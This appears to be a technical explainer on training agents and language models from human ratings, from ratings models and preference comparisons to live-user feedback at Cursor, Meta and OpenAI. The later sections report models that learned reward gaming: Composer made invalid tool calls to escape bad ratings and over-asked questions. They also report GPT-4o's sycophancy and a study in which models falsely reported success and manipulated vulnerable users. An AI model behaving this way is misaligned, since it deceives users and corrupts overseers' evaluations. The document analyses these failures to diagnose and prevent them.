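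Developers can inspect a learned model of the ratings before anyone runs the agent. In a small task, a program can search the predicted ratings for a loop with a positive total, and Knox and Stone found such loops this way in most of their trainers' models. They could also test many discount factors on the ratings of 19 people from an earlier study. With a direct update, each new discount factor would have needed new training sessions.

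### Training after the person leaves

Zhang and colleagues designed GUIDE so that training could continue after the person stops rating. While the person is rating, GUIDE adds each rating to the task's own reward and gives the sum to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Meanwhile, a second network learns to predict the rating from the state and action, with one trajectory in five held out to check for overfitting. This network supplies the ratings once the person stops.

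The 50 trainers knew nothing about the algorithm. In the two maze games, an agent earned 10 points for finding a treasure or catching an opponent and lost 1 for every step. Ten minutes of human feedback raised the success rate by up to 30 per cent compared with the same reinforcement learning method without feedback.

Adding up human ratings usually risks rewarding an agent for looping endlessly, but GUIDE's penalty on each step prevented that. The ratings lay between −1 and 1, and the penalty was large enough that a step's total could not exceed 0 until the agent reached its goal. A task without such a penalty would lack this protection. Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms and a version of Deep TAMER for continuous actions. They did not compare it with a direct update such as COACH, so their results do not show whether GUIDE or a direct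 update would teach faster while the person is present.

In Pref-GUIDE, Ji and Chen kept GUIDE's first phase, including its recorded ratings and partly trained agents, and changed only how the program learns from the ratings afterwards. They turned the ratings into comparisons:

1. The program takes ten consecutive clips, which cover five seconds, and compares the ratings of every pair.
2. If two ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, it records no preference. Otherwise it records that the person preferred the clip with the higher rating.
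3. It trains a reward model, r, on these comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula for the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B: exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Adding the same number to both rewards leaves this probability unchanged. A slow drift in the rater's standard therefore mostly cancels, as a baseline does under the score rule. Comparing clips also produces more data, since ten minutes of rating yield 1,200 clips but about 10,800 different pairs if the window moves forward one clip at a time.

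The agents then trained without a person for another 15 minutes on bowling and 50 minutes on each maze game. Models built from one person's comparisons beat GUIDE on all three games for the 15 raters with the best cognitive-test scores, but not for the full group of 50. Ji and Chen had all 50 models vote on each pair of clips and trained a new model on the average vote. The new model did best with both groups of raters, and in both maze games it beat an expert-designed reward based on distances and explored area. Training one model on everyone's pooled comparisons worked better on bowling but worse on the mazes, where people's ratings conflicted more.

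Voting requires stored models, so that a program can run 50 of them on the same clip after the raters have gone. Ji and Chen also used the votes to check what the raters wanted. For example, the votes favoured an agent that explored the maze over one that stayed near the start.

### Rating whole clips

Pref-GUIDE starts from ratings that people give moment by moment. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) have people rate whole clips on a scale such as bad, neutral and good. Their method, R4, uses only the order of the ratings. It picks one clip from each rating level, predicts a reward for every step and adds these up into a return for each clip. It then ranks the clips by return and reduces the mean squared difference between the ranks and the ratings. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the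 loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Ordinary ranks change in jumps, so R4 uses a smooth approximation that has a gradient.

Kharyal and colleagues proved that a reward function minimizes the loss exactly when it ranks all differently rated clips in the same order as the person did. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no errors and that the model can represent the person's true reward function. Even then, several reward functions may fit the ratings, and they can disagree about behaviour that nobody has rated.

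On three of six simulated robot tasks, R4 learned faster than an earlier rating method, RbRL, and three methods that learn from comparisons. It ended with higher returns than these methods on four of the six. Each method had the same number of human judgements, but a comparison requires a person to watch two clips, so the comparison methods would have taken more of a person's time.

Eight people then rated clips of simulated robots, giving 100 ratings per task. Seven rated a reaching arm and six rated a hopping robot. They chose their own scales, which had between 4 and 12 levels, and some used a level only once. Kharyal and colleagues trained five reward models from each person's ratings, and a separate agent from each model. Agents trained with R4 learned faster and earned more reward than those trained with RbRL on both tasks (p < 0.006). Participants rated their workload at 2.05 on a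 scale from 1 to 7.

The study covers few people and compares R4 only with RbRL. It also measures success by the task's built-in reward, although people often gave different ratings to clips that earned similar amounts of it. They may have made mistakes or noticed qualities that the built-in reward ignores. If they noticed such qualities, the score would not reflect how well an agent did what its rater wanted.

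### Estimating a gradient from comparisons

Another approach improves the policy directly from people's comparisons, without a reward model or assigning credit to single actions. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, slightly change the policy's parameters and ask people whether the result is better. "Zeroth-order" means the method uses only the values of a function, not its derivatives.

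Let V(θ) be the expected reward of a run under the policy with parameters θ, and let d be the number of parameters. One update has five steps:

1. Pick a random direction v of length 1, and make a second policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is a small distance.
2. Run both policies N times to get N pairs of runs.
3. Ask M people which run in each pair is better, and find the fraction p who prefer the run from the changed policy.
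4. Convert each fraction into a difference in reward, log(p/(1 − p)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula in reverse. Average the differences over the pairs.
5. Change θ by α (d/μ) v times that average.

For a small μ, V(θ + μv) − V(θ) is close to μ v · ∇V. Multiplying by (d/μ)v gives d (v · ∇V) v, and the average of this over all directions is ∇V. If 730 people out of 1,000 prefer the changed policy's run, the estimated difference in V is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. With ten people the estimate is crude, since 7 votes give 0.85 and 8 votes give 1.39. The program has to keep p, the fraction who prefer the changed policy's run, away from 0 and 1, where the logarithm is infinite.

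Zhang and Ying proved a limit on the expected squared length of the gradient at an update picked at random from the run. This length is zero where no small change improves the policy. With H the number of steps in a run and T the number of updates, the limit is a constant times

Hd/T + d² √(log M / M) + Hd√d/√N

The middle term depends on the number of raters per pair. The square root is 0.48 for 10 raters, 0.21 for 100 and 0.083 for 1,000, and halving that last value takes about 4,900 raters.

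Collecting more pairs can't make up for having too few raters per pair. Suppose the changed policy is better by 0.5 in nine pairs out of ten and worse by 6 in the tenth, which makes it worse by 0.15 on average. People prefer it 62 per cent of the time in the first nine pairs and almost never in the tenth, so it gets 56 per cent of all votes. With one rater per pair, the program gets only this share of votes and moves towards the worse policy, however many pairs it collects. With many raters per pair, it recovers the differences of 0.5 and −6 and moves towards the better policy.

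Step 5 multiplies any error in the estimated difference by d/μ, so a very small μ magnifies that error. Zhang and Ying therefore use a moderate μ. They show that the number of comparisons their guarantee requires grows roughly with the eighth power of d, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies it by about 256.

They tested the method on a simulated grid where the agent's moves sometimes reversed at random. Each update used a million judgements, from 1,000 simulated raters on each of 1,000 pairs. The final policy earned 1.94 ± 0.09, compared with 1.80 ± 0.09 for a standard method that first fits a reward model. When they split the raters into groups that worked on different parameters in parallel, learning was faster but the final policy was worse, which they attribute to having fewer raters per pair.

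Two later papers extend the theory. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) adds a safety requirement, for which people also judge whether individual runs are harmful, and allows the length of runs to vary between updates. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to networks of agents, where people compare the behaviour of each agent's neighbourhood. Neither reduces the number of comparisons enough for one person to train an agent alone.

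### Whether people can tell that their feedback helped

With any of these methods, someone has to decide whether to keep the new policy. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested how well people make this decision. Its 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected the actions they disagreed with. The program then chose, from a small set of ready-made policies, the one that agreed with most of the corrections. Each participant did this five times.

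In the group that received every update automatically, 65 per cent of updates improved the agent's average score over 18 test boards. The other three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. One group saw them on the board where they had given feedback, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the most revealing board rejected it 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with only 42.0 per cent for people who saw the original board. Yet those who saw the original board were more likely to say that the demonstrations had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent. The group that saw the most revealing boards also ended up with the best agents, with an average score of 9.77, compared with 8.11 for the group that received every update automatically.

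A trainer's impression that the agent is improving is therefore weak evidence, especially if the trainer watches only the situations they have been rating. Solomon and colleagues found the most revealing board using the game's scoring formula, which a developer who relies on human ratings does not have. A model of the ratings could replace the formula. The program could run both policies in many situations and show the trainer those where the predicted ratings differ most. This would be useful even if the program trained the policy with direct updates.

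### Matching the method to the conditions

| Condition | Method that fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The person stays throughout and wants to see quick changes | Direct update | Each rating changes the policy at once |
| Praise gets milder as the agent improves | Direct update, without a running average as baseline | Mild praise still strengthens the behaviour |
| Ratings are few, but the agent can train between them | Model of the ratings | Replaying a rating brings the prediction to a fixed value |
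| The person leaves before training ends | Model, from comparisons of nearby ratings | The model can go on supplying ratings |
| Many people rate, with uneven care | One model per person, with a vote | Averaging the votes reduces individual errors |
| People can judge a whole run but not single actions | Model trained on ratings of clips | The model works out how much each step contributed |
| A policy with few parameters, a simulator and very many raters | Zeroth-order update | It needs neither a reward model nor credit for single actions |

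No one has compared all these methods with the same people on the same task, so the table is based on how each method works and on separate experiments.

A developer who is unsure can start with a direct update and record every state, action, rating and time, along with the probability the policy gave each action. This log is enough to train a model of the ratings later, which the final policy and total ratings alone would not be.

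## Using ratings from live users to train language models

Companies that run language models can collect ratings from users. A user presses a thumbs-up, accepts a suggested line of code or undoes an edit, and a program turns that reaction into a number. The score rule still applies, but the user is rating a whole reply, which may consist of hundreds of actions.

### One rating for many tokens

In a reply y to a prompt x, the probability of each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole reply, so its logarithm is a sum:

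log π(y|x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

The score rule for one rated reply, given in gradient form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is therefore

Δθ = α (f − b) Σ_t ∇log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

where b is a baseline for the prompt. Lambert notes that developers normally set the discount factor to 1 for text, which makes this an eligibility trace that never decays, with a single rating at the end. Every token gets the same multiplier, f − b. Tokens that the model was almost certain to write still change very little, because of the score rule's factor 1 − π, so the update acts mainly where the reply could have gone another way.

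Suppose someone asks a chat program about a museum, and it replies with three sentences that give the right opening time, wrongly say entry is free, and name the right bus. The user presses thumbs-down, which is scored as −1. With no baseline, the update applies the same multiplier to all three sentences, so it makes the two correct ones less likely along with the mistake.

Applying one rating to every token in a reply adds noise to the update but no bias, so the errors average out over many ratings. Treat each sentence as one action, and suppose the model gets the price right 70 per cent of the time and has two equally likely wordings for the opening time. Users give +1 to a reply with no mistake and −1 to any other. On average, each rating moves the preference for the right price over the wrong one by 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.84 step sizes. The wording does not affect the rating, so its average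 update is zero, but each rating still moves it by one step size in a random direction. After 100 ratings with a small step, the right price has gained about 84 step sizes and the wording has drifted by about 10. Longer replies add more noise.

Many programs divide the sum by the number of tokens in the reply, a shortcut that adds a bias. Lambert attributes the division to coding practice, not to the derivation. It has the same effect as dividing the net rating by the reply's length. A thumbs-down then counts as −0.02 per token for a 50-token reply but only −0.002 for a 500-token reply, so the update favours long replies among bad ones and short replies among good ones.

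### A baseline from several replies

If the model writes several replies to the same prompt, the baseline can come from their ratings. In the leave-one-out method that Lambert describes, the baseline for each reply is the average rating of the others. Because this baseline does not depend on the reply being rated, subtracting it does not change the average update. If four replies are rated 1, 1, 1 and −1, the baselines are 1/3 for each good reply and 1 for the bad one, and the net ratings are 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and −2.

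These net ratings add up to zero, so if all four replies open with the same sentence, the four updates to that sentence cancel exactly, and only the parts where the replies differ can change. Without the baseline, the shared sentence would have received a total weight of +2 just for appearing in all four replies.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, subtracts the whole group's average rating from each rating, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The division discards the overall size of the differences, so ratings of 1, 1, 1 and −1 become 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, and so do ratings of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4.

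A live user usually sees one reply and reacts once, so there is no group of replies to compare. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an open version of a code-completion trainer, dropped GRPO because it needs such a group. The trainer instead used the rating itself as the advantage and limited the size of each update. The results don't test learning from people, though, because the team had too few users and had a language model score the completions.

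### Finding the sentence that earned the rating

One way to divide the credit is to estimate the expected rating before and after each sentence of the reply, and credit the sentence with the change. In the museum example, the expected rating is 0.4 at the start (0.7 − 0.3) and still 0.4 after the first sentence. It falls to −1 after the second sentence, which gives the wrong price, and stays at −1 after the third. The changes are 0, −1.4 and 0, so only the sentence with the wrong price is blamed.

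*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes VinePPO, which estimates these values by generating several continuations from each point and averaging their scores. The survey's formula subtracts the estimate before each token from the final rating. In the museum example, this gives −1.4 for each of the first two sentences and 0 (−1 minus −1) for the third, so the third sentence is no longer penalized but the first still is. Either version needs scores for continuations that no user saw, so using it with live ratings requires a model of the ratings.

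Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, also start from a reward model. They replace each sentence with variants, measure how the reply's score changes, and use the changes to divide the score among the sentences and then among the tokens. They warn that a finer division can amplify noise when people have judged only the whole reply, and report steadier training with sentences as the main unit. But every share is a positive fraction of the total, so if the score is negative, correct sentences also get a negative share. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) instead uses the reward model's gradients to decide how strongly to update each token position.

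The problem grows with the length of the task. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains agents on runs of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens, where one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct such a mistake at the turn where it occurs. The training program inserts a short hint at that turn, such as a list of the tools that exist, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model without the hint towards those probabilities, for that turn only. Like a person's correction, the hint indicates what the model should do instead, which a rating does not.

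### Cursor Tab and the price of a suggestion

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, and the user can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains the model on these reactions, which come from more than 400 million requests a day. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected rating is

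0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion is therefore better than showing nothing exactly when p is above 25 per cent. If the model shows the suggestion with probability q, the score rule changes the preference for showing it over showing nothing by an average of 2q(1 − q)(p − 0.25) times the step size. The model never has to output an estimate of p. To set the threshold at c instead, a developer can use ratings of 1 − c and −c.

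Samples where the model showed nothing have a rating of 0, so leaving them out doesn't change the threshold if there is no baseline. But if the program subtracts a baseline of 0.1 from the ratings of shown suggestions and skips the other samples, the threshold rises to 35 per cent.

The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain contrast the method with a filter that an outside programmer found in GitHub Copilot, a rival product. A small separate model used 11 features to score each situation, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15 per cent. Cursor preferred to change the Tab model itself, which already has a detailed representation of the code.

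The policy gradient needs on-policy data, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next step. Releasing a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the number of requests was the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had to dismiss far fewer. The higher acceptance rate alone would be weak evidence of improvement, because a model can raise it by making suggestions only in the easiest cases.

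### Samples that escape a rating

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's agent for editing files and running commands. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions before release. They found the signal still noisy enough to need large batches. In A/B tests, which give different users different versions, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent.

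Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad ratings. The first was to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the program dropped samples that contained them.

The update explains this behaviour without assuming that the model intends to cheat. Suppose that success earns +1 and failure −1, and that a genuine attempt at a hard task succeeds 20 per cent of the time, for an average rating of −0.6. Each failure lowers the preference for a genuine attempt and so raises the probability of everything else, including a broken call. Broken calls never cause an update. If q is the probability of a broken call, the preference for a genuine attempt over a broken call changes by −1.2q(1 − q) step sizes on average. On an easy task with 90 per cent success, it changes by +1.6q(1 − q). Broken calls therefore spread only on tasks where failure is likely.

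Discarding a sample is equivalent to giving it a rating equal to the baseline, or 0 if there is no baseline. If the program subtracts 0.4 from every rating, a genuine attempt that succeeds 60 per cent of the time has an average net rating of −0.2, so it too becomes less likely relative to discarded broken calls, whose net rating is 0. Cursor solved this by including the broken calls as negative examples. Each then has a rating of −1, which is lower than the average for even the attempt that succeeds one time in five.

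In the second failure, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward came from the agent's edits, so a reply that asked a question and changed no code could not lose reward. Tab deliberately uses the same arrangement, in which showing nothing earns 0. If a kept edit earned +1 and an undone edit −1, a question would earn more on average than any edit with less than a 50 per cent chance of surviving, however clear the request. A question would still earn 0 if the agent asked one every time, so nothing in the update would stop the decline in editing. Jackson and colleagues noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward. They do not give the new formula, but a penalty of 0.2 for each question, for example, would lower the break-even point to 40 per cent.

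The average rating can't reveal either failure. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with an average rating of −0.6, and half are easy, with an average of +0.8, so the overall average is 0.1. If every hard task then ends in a broken call that the program discards, the average of the remaining samples rises to 0.8. A developer therefore has to track how many samples are discarded or earn exactly zero, and what the agent was doing in them.

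Most replies in chat programs get no reaction from users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message, which only about 0.1 per cent of messages received. They labelled every message without a heart 0 and trained a model to predict hearts on a million examples, in which they had raised the share of hearts to 10 per cent. If they sampled at random from the messages with hearts and from those without, raising the share multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 for every message, so it does not change which of two replies the model ranks higher.

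The label of 0 is a bigger concern because it covers people who disliked the reply, people who liked it but gave no heart, and people who never use hearts. This would do no harm if satisfied users were equally likely to react to every reply. But Meta's users often gave hearts to close a conversation, so the chance of a reaction depended on the point in the conversation.

### Ratings that reward the wrong thing

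Han and colleagues then trained chat models on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. For each prompt, they generated four replies and trained on the one with the best score. They tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
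| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The optimisation raised hearts from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages. The model's messages also became more cheerful, contained about half as many follow-up questions and sometimes included a goodbye in the middle of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. The reward model had learned from messages in different conversations, where a farewell is a sign that the conversation is ending happily. It then gave farewells a higher score among replies to the same prompt, even though the conversation might not have been ending. A direct update with a separate baseline for each prompt would favour a farewell only if the farewell itself got more hearts for that prompt.

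OpenAI had a more serious version of the problem in April 2025. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that had become sycophantic, meaning too eager to please and agree. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and down, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift. It did not report how much the thumbs signal contributed on its own.

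Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the changes could still favor agreement when combined. Suppose an honest correction scores 0.5 higher than agreement on the main signal, and agreement scores 0.2 higher on each of three new signals. With one new signal added, the correction still leads by 0.3, but with all three, agreement leads by 0.1.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs up and down, among other things, so this one partly repeated the training signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users give a thumbs-up moments after a reply, so the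 update receives no rating for advice that turns out badly a month later.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how such a shift starts. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and let A be 1 if the reply endorses it and 0 if not. When training pushes gently towards a reward r with strength β, the rate of endorsement changes by approximately

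β Cov(A, r) = β p(1 − p)(r̄₁ − r̄₀)

where p is the original rate, and r̄₁ and r̄₀ are the average rewards of endorsing and correcting replies. This covariance is also what the score rule follows. Training makes endorsement more common if it earns more on average, and it changes little if the model almost never endorsed the belief to begin with.

To compare the rewards for endorsing and correcting a user's mistake, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 replies of each kind per question. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made endorsement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

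Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when people rate replies to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt will prefer the reply that confirms it. Live users always rate replies to their own prompts, so the conjecture, though untested, gives a reason to expect more sycophancy from live users' thumbs ratings than from paid raters. Replacing people with automated graders may not solve the problem, because *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that GRPO can also amplify a pressure to agree already in a grader's instructions, for instance when they equate being supportive with validating the user.

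Training can also teach a model to treat some users differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a small safety-trained model on thumbs up and down from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but hit an error that the user could not see. It learned to report success, because admitting the error brought negative ratings. In another, simulated users asked for support in harmful habits and rewarded the model for giving it. The model learned to encourage these users even when they made up only 2 per cent of all users, and it still behaved properly with everyone else.

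A small minority has this much influence because the score rule raises the average rating separately in each state. If the conversation contains clues to the kind of user, as it did here, conversations with the 2 per cent form their own states, where the ratings of the other 98 per cent carry little weight. Williams and colleagues used KTO, a method for learning from separate thumbs up and down, and found similar results with a second method, which they attribute to the feedback rather than the algorithm.

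They also had a language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. As with Composer's broken calls, removing a conversation takes away its reward but adds no penalty, and milder manipulation that gets past the filter still earns a thumbs-up. The users were simulated and some settings were deliberately unrealistic, so the results show that this training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products.

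### Reactions in words

A follow-up message can also serve as a rating. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large collections of real conversations and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Praise was sometimes misleading. In many of the praised replies in one collection, the model had given in to an attempt to get round its safety rules. They report that training towards praised replies and away from criticised ones can make a model worse.

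A stronger model then rewrote the criticised replies, using the users' complaints. Training on these rewrites helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that this is partly a problem with the evaluation. Replies written with the feedback resolved the user's complaint 16 to 27 per cent more often on real data, but language models judging the replies often failed to recognise the corrected one and preferred general improvements in style.

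The earlier study shows a sign of the same problem. Its reward model compared rewrites made with and without the feedback. It scored the rewrite made with feedback higher in 19 per cent of pairs when given only the user's original request, and in 48 per cent when also given the complaint. To measure whether learning from the user worked, a judge therefore needs information about what the user wanted.

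### Locating the fault

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe work on Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict hearts, thumbs and whether the user would continue the conversation, but judged them unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. One reason was that users often skipped the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the models favoured long answers over questions. Composer's reward had the opposite effect and taught the agent to ask too many questions. Another reason was that the share of positive ratings varied between kinds of conversation, so the models could score well by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the reply. A separate baseline for each prompt would remove this error.

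The twelfth version failed because the model of the ratings was flawed. A reward model trained on user traffic scored this version's replies higher in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, against 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. A second reward model, trained on internal data, scored them higher in only 43.7 per cent. In live use, one measure of engagement stayed flat and the other fell by 2.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning, and they use the predicted user reactions only as extra scores for choosing which replies to train on.

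In an A/B test, a model trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic did better than one trained on prompts from earlier versions, by 10.6 per cent on depth of engagement and 1.6 per cent on breadth.

A developer can narrow down the fault by comparing the ratings used in training with users' ratings of the new model and with a measure not used in training.

| Ratings during training | Ratings from live users | Independent measure | Where to look first |
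|---|---|---|---|
| No clear rise | No clear rise | No change | Noise, batch size or the update itself |
| Rise | No rise | No change or a fall | The model of the ratings, or data from old policies |
| Rise | Rise, but fewer replies have ratings | Fall | Discarded and zero-rated samples |
| Rise | Rise | Fall | What the ratings reward |

Better credit assignment and more data can help with the problems in the first two rows, but they worsen the one in the last row, because a more accurate update optimizes the policy for the wrong ratings faster.

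The independent measure should also draw on people other than the users who gave the ratings. A developer can take a random sample of live conversations in which the user held a mistaken belief, write one reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects the belief, and have both the user and a stranger rate the two replies. If only the users prefer agreement, the problem comes from who does the rating. If the strangers prefer it too, new raters will not solve the problem, and the reward needs a separate term for accuracy.
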